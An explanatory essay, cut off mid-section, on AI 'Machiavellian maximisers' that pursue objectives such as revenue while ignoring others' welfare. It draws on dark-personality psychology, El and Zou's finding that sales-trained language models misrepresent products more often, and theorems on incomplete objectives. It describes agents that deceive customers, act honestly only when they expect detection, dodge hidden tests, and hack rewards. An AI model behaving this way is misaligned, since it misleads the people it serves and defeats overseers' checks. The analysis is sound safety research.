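# The Machiavellian Maximiser: AI That Pursues Its Objective at Others' Expense

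## What the phrase means and where its parts come from

A Machiavellian maximiser is an AI system that always takes the action with the highest expected score on its objective, where the objective gives no weight to anyone else's welfare. Such a system treats others well, or uses, deceives or harms them, depending on which gives the higher expected score. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. "Maximiser" comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. "Machiavellian" is used here in its sense from personality psychology, where it names a trait that people have to different degrees.

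Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer online customers' questions and recommend products, and scores it only on revenue. A pair of headphones costs £100. Out of every 100 people who ask about them, 30 buy after an honest description. If the agent also falsely says the headphones are waterproof, 40 buy, but four of them find out and get refunds. Honesty brings in £3,000 and the false claim brings in £3,600 after refunds, so an agent that seeks only revenue makes the false claim.

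Nobody told this agent to lie, and it has nothing against the customers. Its calculation counts the four who complained as £400 of lost revenue and leaves out the people who keep the headphones and ruin them in the rain. If 15 of the 40 customers asked for refunds, the false claim would bring in only £2,500, and the agent would describe the headphones honestly, again because that would bring in more revenue.

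El and Zou (2025) built a laboratory version of the shop in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and another language model, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model further on its winning pitches. After this training, both models made more claims that departed from the product descriptions, despite instructions to stay truthful.

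The effect was small: Llama misrepresented the product in 2.28% of its pitches before training and in 2.60% after the more elaborate of two training methods, or about one extra false pitch in 300. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The trained Llama does seem to be more persuasive, since human judges preferred its text in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's results fit the story of the shop less well. Under the simpler method, its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches beat those of the untrained model only slightly more than half the time. Training on sales alone can therefore make false claims more common, but these results are weak evidence that the false claims increased sales.

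### Objective, reward and maximiser

An objective is whatever an agent tries to raise by its choices. Decision theorists write it as a function U that gives every possible outcome a score. In the shop, U is the money received. An agent seldom knows for certain what will follow from an action, so it cannot just pick the best outcome from a list. It can, however, take the score of each outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

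E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, and E[U | a] is the expected value of U if the agent does a. A maximiser always chooses the action with the highest E[U | a]. For a single customer, the honest description has an expected value of 0.30 × £100 = £30 and the false one 0.36 × £100 = £36, where 0.36 is the chance of a sale that the customer does not reverse.

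The rule sets no amount that counts as enough, so an action worth £36 beats one worth £35.99, however else they differ. Something counts for its own sake only if it is included in U. A customer's disappointment can change the agent's choice only by changing the expected revenue, for example through a refund or a bad review.

Reward is a number that a training process gives a system for its behaviour. It is different from the system's goal, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, a person or a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make the kinds of action that scored well more likely. El and Zou use a cruder, related method that keeps the winning pitch, discards the other, and trains the system on what remains. Neither method writes "revenue" into the system as its goal.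 Training leaves the system with dispositions that happened to earn reward. These might amount to pursuing revenue, but they might equally amount to pursuing customers' approval, or just to a habit of using superlatives.

So a system rewarded only for revenue does not necessarily have revenue as its objective. A programmer can build a revenue maximiser directly by writing down U and a procedure that searches for the best action. The agent in the headphone example is defined as a maximiser. Qwen and Llama were trained on sales, and El and Zou's results do not show that either computes anything like E[U | a].

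### From Machiavelli to the dark factor

In *The Prince*, printed in 1532, Niccolò Machiavelli advised new rulers on how to get and keep power. Historians disagree about whether he was a cynic, a patriot or the first modern political scientist, and the psychologists who borrowed his name took no position. In 1955 one of those psychologists, Richard Christie, set out to study people who manipulate others. Researchers had written a great deal about the followers of political and religious movements but very little about the leaders. Christie guessed that successful manipulators would have little feeling for the people they manipulated, little concern for conventional morality, no serious mental illness, and no strong commitment to an ideology.

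He and Florence Geis turned this sketch into a questionnaire of 20 statements, the Mach IV, and published their results in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). One statement is that you should hide your real reasons for what you do unless it is useful to reveal them. People who agreed with such statements were more likely to cheat in experimental games. Most people score somewhere in the middle of the scale.

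In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism and a milder, non-clinical form of psychopathy as the "Dark Triad". Other psychologists proposed further dark traits, such as sadism and spitefulness, and the scales for all of them overlapped heavily. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that they overlap because every dark trait is a variant of a single disposition, the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They compare D to g, the general factor of intelligence that psychologists posit to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Their studies had more than 2,000 participants, according to the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They fitted a statistical model to 93 questionnaire items covering nine traits, with each answer reflecting one general factor plus a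 factor specific to the trait. The data supported the general factor, and once the model included it, the specific traits rarely added much to predictions of behaviour.

*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) restates the definition of D as the "general tendency to maximize one's individual utility" while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" disutility for others, accompanied by "beliefs that serve as justifications". Utility includes money, status and pleasures such as feeling superior. Disutility is any harm or loss to another person. For the 2019 study, the researchers dropped a scale called Self-Interest that they had used the year before, reasoning that wanting possessions, recognition or happiness for oneself rarely leaves other people worse off. Wanting things for oneself, however strongly, is therefore not enough for D, which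 also requires disutility for others.

Moshagen and colleagues also tested the new questionnaire against behaviour. In one task, participants could cheat to get out of a tedious search exercise, and those with higher D scores were more inclined to do so. They also suggest how the dark traits differ: a person high in psychopathy may hardly notice the harm he does, a sadist gains something from the harm itself, and a Machiavellian notices the harm "without caring".

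### How far the human trait fits a machine

Much of D's definition could describe the headphone agent. Maximising one's individual utility is the rule "choose the action a that maximises E[U | a]". An agent disregards or accepts disutility for others when U has no term for them. The Machiavellian variant fits best, because deceiving people requires an accurate idea of what they believe and want. Without a model of its customers, the agent could not work out that the word "waterproof" sells headphones.

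Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to infer what others feel, from affective empathy, the capacity to share it. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argue that current work on artificial empathy develops only the cognitive kind, and that this makes manipulation possible, as it does in people with dark personalities.

Other parts of the definition carry over badly. One is "malevolently provoking" harm, because a revenue objective places no value on a customer's loss in itself. "One's individual utility" also needs care. In D, a person's utility is some gain to that person, whereas U is only the score that an agent acts on. U could measure profit for the shop's owners or meals delivered to a food bank, and the agent need not gain from either.

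Lulla and colleagues gave questionnaires and tasks to 318 people and found that the main link between the three traits of the Dark Triad was affective dissonance, which means responding to other people's suffering with pleasure or some other inappropriate emotion. Earlier research had found the same. These results are correlations, so they don't show that affective dissonance causes the traits. But if the finding is right, a feeling is part of what holds the human traits together, and an AI that maximises revenue doesn't need that feeling. It would behave similarly because its objective leaves something out. It would also lack the shame and guilt that restrain most people, including quite a few who score high on the Mach IV.

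A bare maximiser also lacks the justifying beliefs. Moshagen and colleagues give as examples a sense of entitlement, a view of the world as a competitive jungle, and the conviction that stupid people deserve to be exploited. People presumably hold such beliefs so that they can keep thinking well of themselves, but a bare maximiser has no self-image to protect. This may make it worse than its human counterpart in one respect, since a person who cannot find an excuse sometimes stops.

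The manipulator in Christie's original sketch also differs from a maximiser in that he has no strong ideological commitment and bends easily. A maximiser is flexible about means but, like a fanatic, completely rigid about its end.

Finally, human dark traits come in clusters, but the formula gives no reason to expect that in a machine. A machine that maximises revenue need not be vain, for example. Language models may be different, because they learn from text that people wrote. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned frontier models (trained them a little further) on personality questionnaire items, in some cases as few as 36, and report that the models' behaviour shifted well beyond those items, in patterns close to those of the human participants. But this is a second route to Machiavellian behaviour, which works by imitating a human type and requires no maximising. Scheming talk from a chatbot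 is therefore poor evidence that anything inside it maximises an objective, and a real maximiser might sound honest and kind if that raised its score.

### The careless-goal hypothesis

AI researchers were already using the adjective "Machiavellian" in 2023, when Pan, Chan and colleagues asked in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* whether agents trained to maximise reward naturally learn to be Machiavellian. They built a benchmark of text games to measure this. The explicit link to D comes from a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

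The thread belongs to an early 2024 post, *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, which proposed, among other things, that developers select against the worst personality traits in AI systems. Its main example was spite, the desire to frustrate others for its own sake. In March, David Althaus, who had co-written a report on malevolent people in power, asked why the post singled out spite. He wrote that dark traits cluster in humans, citing the dark factor, and that nobody can rule out that they will cluster in AIs too. Anthony DiGiovanni answered that spite was better studied and that it was easier to say which training environments would encourage it.

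A month later, a commenter signing as Zar Amareis drew a different lesson from the definition of D, arguing that its core is "carelessness" rather than selfishness. A careless intelligent system that pursues a careless goal should therefore be expected to show dark traits, and these should be stronger and more refined the more intelligent it is. The commenter adds that some of the human traits may come from the way D interacts with the human mind. That would explain much of the mismatch above, because a system without the vanity, cruelty and excuses would still pursue its goal without regard for anyone.

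The comment is a few sentences long and offers no derivation or experiment, so it is only a hypothesis. Its most useful suggestion is that a goal is careless when it involves no "consensual input from other systems". More exactly, an agent can fully achieve a careless goal whatever happens to other beings and whatever they agree to. Revenue is a careless goal even though customers normally agree to pay. A customer who wrongly believes the headphones are waterproof has agreed to buy something else, and the agent can also raise revenue by charging a card without asking. A goal such as "customers who know the facts and are still glad a month later that they bought" is different, because the agent cannot achieve it without the customers' agreement.

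The hypothesis requires both a careless system and a careless goal. A human salesman on commission has a careless goal, but most salesmen also have scruples that the commission does not reward. Even a careless system with a careless goal will not necessarily behave in a Machiavellian way. A chess engine has no concern for anyone, pursues a goal that does not depend on anyone's welfare, and plays better than any human, yet it does no harm because all it can do is move pieces. The system must also have a harmful action available that scores higher than every harmless one. Greater intelligence makes a system with many options more likely to find such an action, which is probably the best way to understand the claim that dark traits grow with intelligence. Amareis is elsewhere sceptical of speculation about what a "generic" superintelligence would do, which is a further reason to read the hypothesis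 as a conditional claim about careless systems with careless goals.

The comment concludes that an AI under human control would still need restraining if its goal were careless. The headphone agent, for example, does what the shop scores it for, and the shop can switch it off at any moment, but customers still buy headphones that will not survive the rain.

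## Indifference, selfishness and malice: an exact definition tested on hard cases

The headphone agent is a Machiavellian maximiser and a chess engine is not, although neither cares about anyone. The difference comes out once the definition is exact. An AI system is a Machiavellian maximiser if it meets four conditions:

1. It always takes the available action with the highest expected score on its objective.
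2. Other people's welfare has no weight in that objective.
3. It predicts people well enough to use them.
4. No side constraint stops it from using, deceiving or harming them. A side constraint is a rule that forbids an action however much it would raise the score.

Real systems can only come close to meeting this definition, because none finds the best action every time and skill at predicting people comes in degrees. Dropping any one condition leaves a different kind of agent, with different dangers.

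Suppose first that the headphone agent doesn't maximise. It needs £3,000 from every hundred enquiries and stops searching when it finds a pitch that brings in that much. The honest description does, so the agent may well use it. It may just as well use the false claim if it tries that first, because it doesn't reject a pitch for being false. The agent is still callous, but it has no consistent reason to prefer the lie.

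An agent that gives other people's welfare some weight will pass up many lies that would benefit it. It may still lie when it expects the overall benefit to exceed the harm. An AI that maximises everyone's welfare also has its own dangers.

An agent that cannot predict people can harm them only as a side effect of what it does. For example, a factory controller with no representation of the villagers downstream might raise output by dumping waste in a river. It cannot lie to the villagers because it does not represent their beliefs, but with enough waste it could still kill more of them than a skilled liar would.

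A maximiser with side constraints has strange priorities but behaves decently. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding, cooperative people whose one quirk is that they spend their money on paperclips. They legally become the most powerful group on Earth and turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and ample share. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a group killing everyone else and taking their things.

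Constraints protect people only from the harms they cover. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the worry that a system with long-term goals will pursue the "nearest unblocked strategy", the harmful plan closest to the one its rules forbid. For instance, a rule against false statements leaves the headphone agent free to advertise with a photograph of a swimming pool. So the fourth condition should be read strictly, and an agent with rules should still count as unconstrained if those rules leave it a profitable way to use people.

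### Agents that resemble it

A selfish agent pursues its own interests, such as money, comfort or survival. A Machiavellian maximiser need not benefit from its objective, which might be to plant as many trees as possible. A selfish person may also have scruples, or want things they can get without wronging anyone.

Malevolence differs from indifference in that harm is part of the aim. Niemi and Young (2013), in *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, used a standard psychological task that separates the two. Participants chose how to divide points between themselves and an imagined stranger. In one example, they could take 500 and leave the stranger 500, take 560 and leave 300, or take 480 and leave 80. Someone who cares only about their own points takes the 560. Someone who takes the 480 gives up 80 points to leave the stranger 220 worse off.

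The other-regarding weight, w, is the number by which an agent multiplies other people's gains and losses when it adds them to its own score. An agent that decides this way takes the equal split when w is above 0.3, the 480 when w is below about −0.36, and the 560 in between. Indifference is w = 0, well inside the middle range. But real people may choose the equal split because they like equality, without weighing the stranger's points at all.

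Human Machiavellianism doesn't correspond neatly to giving others' welfare zero weight either. Across four of Niemi and Young's samples, people with higher Machiavellianism scores tended to put less value on caring, but the correlations were modest, between −0.17 and −0.32, and the weakest was not statistically significant.

Writers on AI risk have mostly worried about indifference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest, told the economist Bryan Caplan that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", because it could use your atoms for something else. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

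The standard illustration of indifference is the paperclip maximiser from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. His version could manipulate people, because he defines a superintelligence as far better than the best humans in practically every field, including social skills. But the name specifies only an objective, so a paperclip maximiser could also be brilliant at metallurgy and hopeless with people, in which case it would fail the third condition.

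A reward hacker is a system that earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how little dirt its camera sees might cover the lens. The floor stays dirty, but nobody comes to much harm. The headphone agent, by contrast, earns its score by bringing in real revenue, as the shop asked. Reward hacking and Machiavellian behaviour overlap when the easiest way to get an undeserved reward is to fool the person who awards it.

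### Two ways of ignoring other people's complexity

When people say that such an agent "ignores the complexity" of others, they could mean that it models them crudely, or that it models them in great detail but values nothing about them.

The headphone shop shows why the difference matters, in the case where 15 of the 40 customers who buy after the false claim ask for refunds. A crude agent treats every customer as equally likely to buy, so it has to use one pitch for all, and the honest pitch brings in more.

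If the agent has a detailed model of each customer, it can identify the 30 people who will buy anyway, the 10 who will buy only if they hear that the headphones are waterproof, and the four of those 10 who would later ask for their money back. It lies only to the other six. It sells 36 pairs, takes £3,600, and receives no complaints.

The well-informed agent lies to only six people, so in one respect it does less damage than a crude agent that lies to everybody. But the threat of refunds, which kept the crude agent honest, no longer restrains it, and the shop receives no complaints to alert it to the lies. The agent chose those six because they would not protest, so they are probably the customers who most needed protection.

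Detailed indifference is also more dangerous because learning doesn't cure it. An agent with a crude model of people makes wrong predictions that lower its score, so it has an instrumental reason to improve the model (a reason to do something only because it helps to achieve something else). Placing no value on people causes no wrong predictions and doesn't lower the agent's score. As an indifferent agent gets better at its job, its crude model of people should therefore become detailed, while its indifference can remain unchanged. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might think better than humans about ethics, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but he still holds that its designers would have to specify its motives.

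Detailed models of people are not bad in themselves. A good doctor needs detailed models of their patients, and an AI that cared about its customers would need to know which of them were likely to misunderstand a product description.

### A worked example: profit and manipulation

Suppose an agent has two plans. The honest plan makes a profit of 100 and raises other people's welfare by 20. The manipulative plan makes 130 and lowers their welfare by 60. With other-regarding weight w, the scores are:

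honest: 100 + 20w
manipulative: 130 − 60w

The honest plan scores higher when 80w is more than 30, that is, when w is above 0.375. The agent only has to care about others a bit more than a third as much as it cares about profit.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) derives the same kind of threshold for a company founder who chooses between clean and dirty production. She puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage to outsiders, and chooses clean production only if λ is larger than the extra profit from dirty production divided by the damage it does. In the example above, the extra profit is 30 and the difference in others' welfare is 80, so the threshold is 30/80, or 0.375.

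If w is zero and the agent loses 50 when someone detects its manipulation, the manipulative plan has an expected score of 130 − 50p, where p is the probability of detection. This is less than the honest plan's score of 100 when p is above 0.6. An agent that cares nothing for anyone therefore acts honestly whenever it thinks the chance of detection is higher than 60%.

An agent can also have both motives, in which case it is honest when 80w + 50p is more than 30. If w = 0.2, any chance of detection above 28% is enough to keep the agent honest, which may describe many people fairly well.

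At p = 0.7, a caring agent (w = 0.5) and an indifferent one (w = 0) both choose the honest plan, so an observer cannot tell them apart. A malevolent agent (w = −0.5) manipulates, and would do so even if the penalty were certain, because it values the extra profit and the harm together at more than the fine. At p = 0.1, the indifferent agent also manipulates and only the caring one stays honest. Good behaviour under observation is therefore some evidence against malice but almost none against indifference.

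Research on people has the same difficulty. *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance* separates people who follow fairness norms freely from those who follow them to avoid punishment, and both from those who don't follow them. The researchers used brain-based measures as an alternative to questionnaires because bias affects what people report about themselves. An AI's account of its own motives deserves at least as much suspicion, since a Machiavellian maximiser would give whichever account best served its objective.

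One remedy is to watch what the agent does when it thinks nobody is looking. An honest choice at p = 0.1 would show that w is above about 0.31, provided that no side constraint explains the choice. This works only if the agent doesn't suspect a hidden test, because the p in the formula is the agent's own estimate. If it does suspect one, it will act as it does in the open.

Even if w is measured correctly, a value high enough to prevent manipulation is high enough only for the temptations on offer. If the manipulative plan made 200 instead of 130, with no penalty, the threshold would rise from 0.375 to 1.25. An agent that valued other people's welfare as much as profit would then manipulate them. An agent with w = 0 and a firm rule against manipulation would not, however much profit the plan made.

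### A chess engine, a firm and an obedient AI

A chess engine comes close to maximising, and it gives no weight to anyone's welfare. It also has no side constraint in the relevant sense, since the rules of chess only determine which moves are available. But it fails the third condition, because it can predict moves but has no model of its opponent as a person. Bostrom describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as smart within only one narrow domain. If someone gave an engine a chat window and a good model of human psychology without changing its objective, it would have a reason to send messages that unsettle its opponent, and it would meet the definition.

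A profit-seeking firm is harder to classify. Bostrom denies that corporations are single intellects, because their parts are not integrated enough, and a firm whose departments pursue different goals doesn't maximise anything very consistently. If a firm does maximise profit consistently, its classification depends on how its managers treat society's rules. Hart and Zingales quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", by which he meant both law and ethical custom. If the managers treat those rules as binding, the firm has side constraints and is not a Machiavellian maximiser. If they treat a fine as a cost to set against revenue, the law is only a penalty like the 50 above, and the firm fits the definition quite well.

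A firm can behave as if w were zero even when none of its owners is indifferent. Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for the decision that caused it. Such people might vote against dirty production, yet pay full price for shares in a dirty company when they had no say in its decisions. The share price then reflects profit alone, and managers who maximise it ignore concerns that most shareholders have. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy. A vote may not be enough, however. ProMarket's *Where Friedman Was Wrong*, a discussion of their argument, warns that companies whose shareholders judge actions purely by consequences can still drift towards amoral behaviour.

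A follower of Friedman could reply that a firm's indifference does no lasting damage if the owners give their profits to good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this where money can undo the harm, but doubt it where the same act produces both the profit and the damage. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and a later donation to gun control may achieve less than not selling them.

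Suppose an AI obeys its owner in everything, and he tells it to maximise revenue. If that order becomes its objective and it has no other rules, it is in the same position as the headphone agent, and its obedience protects only him. Bostrom warned of this risk when he wrote that developers might build a superintelligence to serve a small group, such as its creators, rather than humanity in general.

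An AI might give its owner's welfare full weight and everyone else's none. Read literally, the second condition would mean this AI isn't Machiavellian, because it cares about somebody. A better definition is that a system is Machiavellian *towards* the people whose welfare it ignores. People can be like this too, as when a devoted father is ruthless with other people's children.

### The humans who served the ants

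The hardest case comes from computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which consists largely of invented memoirs by humans who exist to serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, with little thought for their own safety. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers, and the humans don't know why. They are "not especially troubled", the narrator recalls, and they go on helping the survivors and doing their tasks well.

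These humans are dutiful, but they seem to care more about their duties than about the ants, so they make useless guardians. They are not Machiavellian maximisers, though. They carry out tasks without searching for the best way to raise a score, and they gain nothing by exploiting the ants, so they are harmless as servants.

In the second memoir, the humans now arrange their lives to get as much satisfaction as possible from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms that cover much of the land. They release the anteaters right beside the colonies and then spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. Conitzer connects this story with reward hacking, and here the hack harms the ants. The narrator says that the lost ants "genuinely sadden" the humans, so the humans probably give the ants' welfare some weight, but far too little to make them close the farms.

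In the third memoir, the humans have studied infectious disease in their spare time. They quickly identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but the colonies still collapse because the humans keep working for the ants much as before. Unlike the humans in the first memoir, they have the knowledge and don't act on it. This may be detailed indifference, but the same disaster could happen under humans who care about the ants. Conitzer suggests that the ants' own instructions could be to blame, for instance if they forbade any action based on theories that ants cannot understand. He adds that it doesn't matter for his purposes whether the humans are unhappy, as long as they act the same, because his subject is how badly a limited mind is placed to instruct a far superior one.

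Dutiful service can also come with devotion. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, discusses Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants above all to do her best for a child called Josie. Unlike the ants' servants, who aim only to finish the bridge, Klara aims at Josie's good.

### Niceness as the contrast

Klara is devoted to the one child she was made for. Carlsmith uses "niceness" for something broader, which he introduces with a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he would like to change. Fridman could kill them all as he escapes, but he agreed that he wouldn't.

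Carlsmith explains this by "direct responsiveness to the preferences of the agents you're interacting with". The aliens don't want to die, and for a nice agent that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. A Machiavellian maximiser would know just as well that the aliens want to live, but would use this only to predict that they will resist. In the worked example, if an agent is strong enough to get away with anything, p is zero, and niceness is what keeps it from harming others.

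Niceness requires more than a high value of w, the weight that multiplies gains and losses in welfare. An agent could apply that weight to people without asking them what they want. If a patient refuses an operation that would help her, an agent that weighs only her welfare has a reason to operate anyway, while a nice agent has a reason to accept her refusal. Carlsmith also connects niceness with respect for boundaries such as property, consent and control over one's own body, which work more like side constraints. So a nice agent would leave peaceful paperclip-makers alone even if it thought paperclips worthless, and would help them on their own terms when it would give up little by doing so.

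Carlsmith rejects the view that one should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. He would not tolerate torture even in a private back garden.

Conitzer's last memoir raises a different difficulty, which is that a nice agent needs preferences to respond to. A human council, trying hard to be nice, asks what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. The ants have no preferences about relativistic space travel, and Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could grasp the offer would no longer be the same creatures.

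## Why maximising a simple objective tends to destroy what it leaves out

Conitzer's human council tried to work out everything that would be good for the ants, and got nowhere. The designers of an AI can avoid that difficulty by giving it something simple to maximise, such as revenue, clicks or widgets. The usual argument that this ends badly has four premises:

1. People value many different things.
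2. A simple objective gives no weight to some of them.
3. The omitted things need some of the same resources as the thing that earns the score.
4. A strong maximiser keeps moving resources to whatever earns the score, for as long as this raises it.

If all four are true, the omitted things end up with as little as possible. When the objective is carelessly chosen, such as revenue, the omitted things include everybody's welfare. The agent doesn't need to understand people for this to happen, so the argument also applies to the factory controller that poisons a river.

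In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

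Maximisation often pushes an ignored variable to an extreme, but only if moving that variable helps to raise the score. The headphone agent has no reason to repaint the shop's walls, for example, even though its objective ignores their colour.

### Ten units and two goods

Suppose an agent divides ten units of a resource between two goods, putting x units into one that its objective includes and y units into one that it omits, so x + y = 10. People value both goods, and the first units of each matter more to them than later ones. A simple formula for the true value of a division is √x + √y. In a harsher version, ln x + ln y, no amount of one good can make up for running out of the other.

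| x | y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The agent starts at (2, 8) and maximises only x. At first this helps people, because they had too little x, and the true value rises until the division is equal. Anyone who tested the agent during this stage would conclude that a higher score means a better result. After (5, 5) the score continues to rise while the true value falls. At (8, 2) people are only as well off as they were at the start, and the last unit moved to x lowers the true value by 0.84, nearly two thirds of the total fall from the peak.

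With square roots, the damage stops at 3.16. With logarithms, every tenfold cut in y adds another 2.3 to the damage, without limit as y approaches zero. Square roots might fairly describe the value of pictures on an office wall, since an office without any is merely dull. Logarithms come closer to describing the value of food or breathable air.

The harm in this example depends on diminishing returns. If people valued the goods at a constant rate, so that the true value were x + y, it would be 10 at every division and the agent would do no harm by taking everything for x.

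### Goodhart's law

In the example, x is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It is a good proxy between 2 and 5 and a bad one after that. Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail this way. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

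Goodhart's law applies to more than the loss of things the objective leaves out. A robot that covers its own camera lens also makes its measure unreliable, although it takes resources from nobody. The omitted-variable argument describes one way a proxy can fail, in which the score is perfectly accurate and the harm comes from what the agent gives up to raise it.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

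Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a loss of this kind is certain. In their model, a human cares about a number of attributes of the world, but can change the world only by means of a robot. The human can't list all the attributes for the robot, so the robot's objective depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make these assumptions:

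- The human's utility is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the room that the constraint allows.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective is continuous, increases with each attribute that it includes, and never changes.
- The robot alters the world gradually, and in the end it pushes its score as high as the score can go.

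If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the room to raise one that counts. That would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor may do little harm, so the main theorem addresses how bad the result can get. For any level of utility, however low, the robot's optimisation leaves the human at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is "compact". Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

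Two goods with a constant exchange rate fail this condition, because the agent can keep swapping y for x forever without making anyone worse off. The logarithmic version behaves as the theorem describes. In the square-root version, y cannot go below zero, and people still have 3.16 when it gets there, which is too much for the result to be a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive sufficient condition for the result. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by the room that extra amount takes up. Broadly, incomplete objectives lead to disaster if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as people get more of it. Utility and the constraint must also be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the room taken up by each extra unit of an attribute must not shrink towards zero. At (2, 8) in the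 square-root example, x is twice as sensitive as y. At (5, 5) the two are equal, and every further unit moved from y to x takes from the good people need more and adds to the one they need less.

One illustration is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two, which are easier to measure. The true utility is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. In a simulation of this system, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers score.

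But the damage in this illustration is limited. The best possible result is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. It gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, because negative values also count toward the limit in this formula. So the illustration supports the claim that incomplete objectives eventually cause some loss, but not the more alarming claim that the loss is unlimited.

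Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute takes up room under the constraint, so the goods must compete. Their theorem shows what follows from that competition, but not how much of what people value actually competes with an AI's goals. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, wrote that the theorem says roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. This is slightly unfair, since the theorem also shows that the agent will move into that part of the space. But the NeurIPS meta-review raised a similar doubt about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

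The result also depends on the objective never changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the human can replace the objective at regular intervals, and the robot works slowly and wastes nothing, the human can gain at every step by directing the robot to whichever attributes are currently the most sensitive. In the two-good example, this amounts to stopping the agent at (5, 5), which requires the agent to let itself be stopped.

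### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a shared budget. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Their results cover objectives that score only outcomes, whether written by programmers or learned from human judgements.

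Marklund and colleagues begin with two robots. One runs on a neural network with random settings, so it falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, so it rearranges the world into an arbitrary state, which is likely to be catastrophic. They set a safety threshold between the two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. In their model, disasters therefore come from competent agents rather than clumsy ones, which are fairly safe.

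They prove that an agent which fully optimises its objective can stay above the threshold only if the objective contains at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1 / p) × D

Here p is the average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary objective. The designer has to specify enough acceptable outcomes that at least one turns out to be possible.

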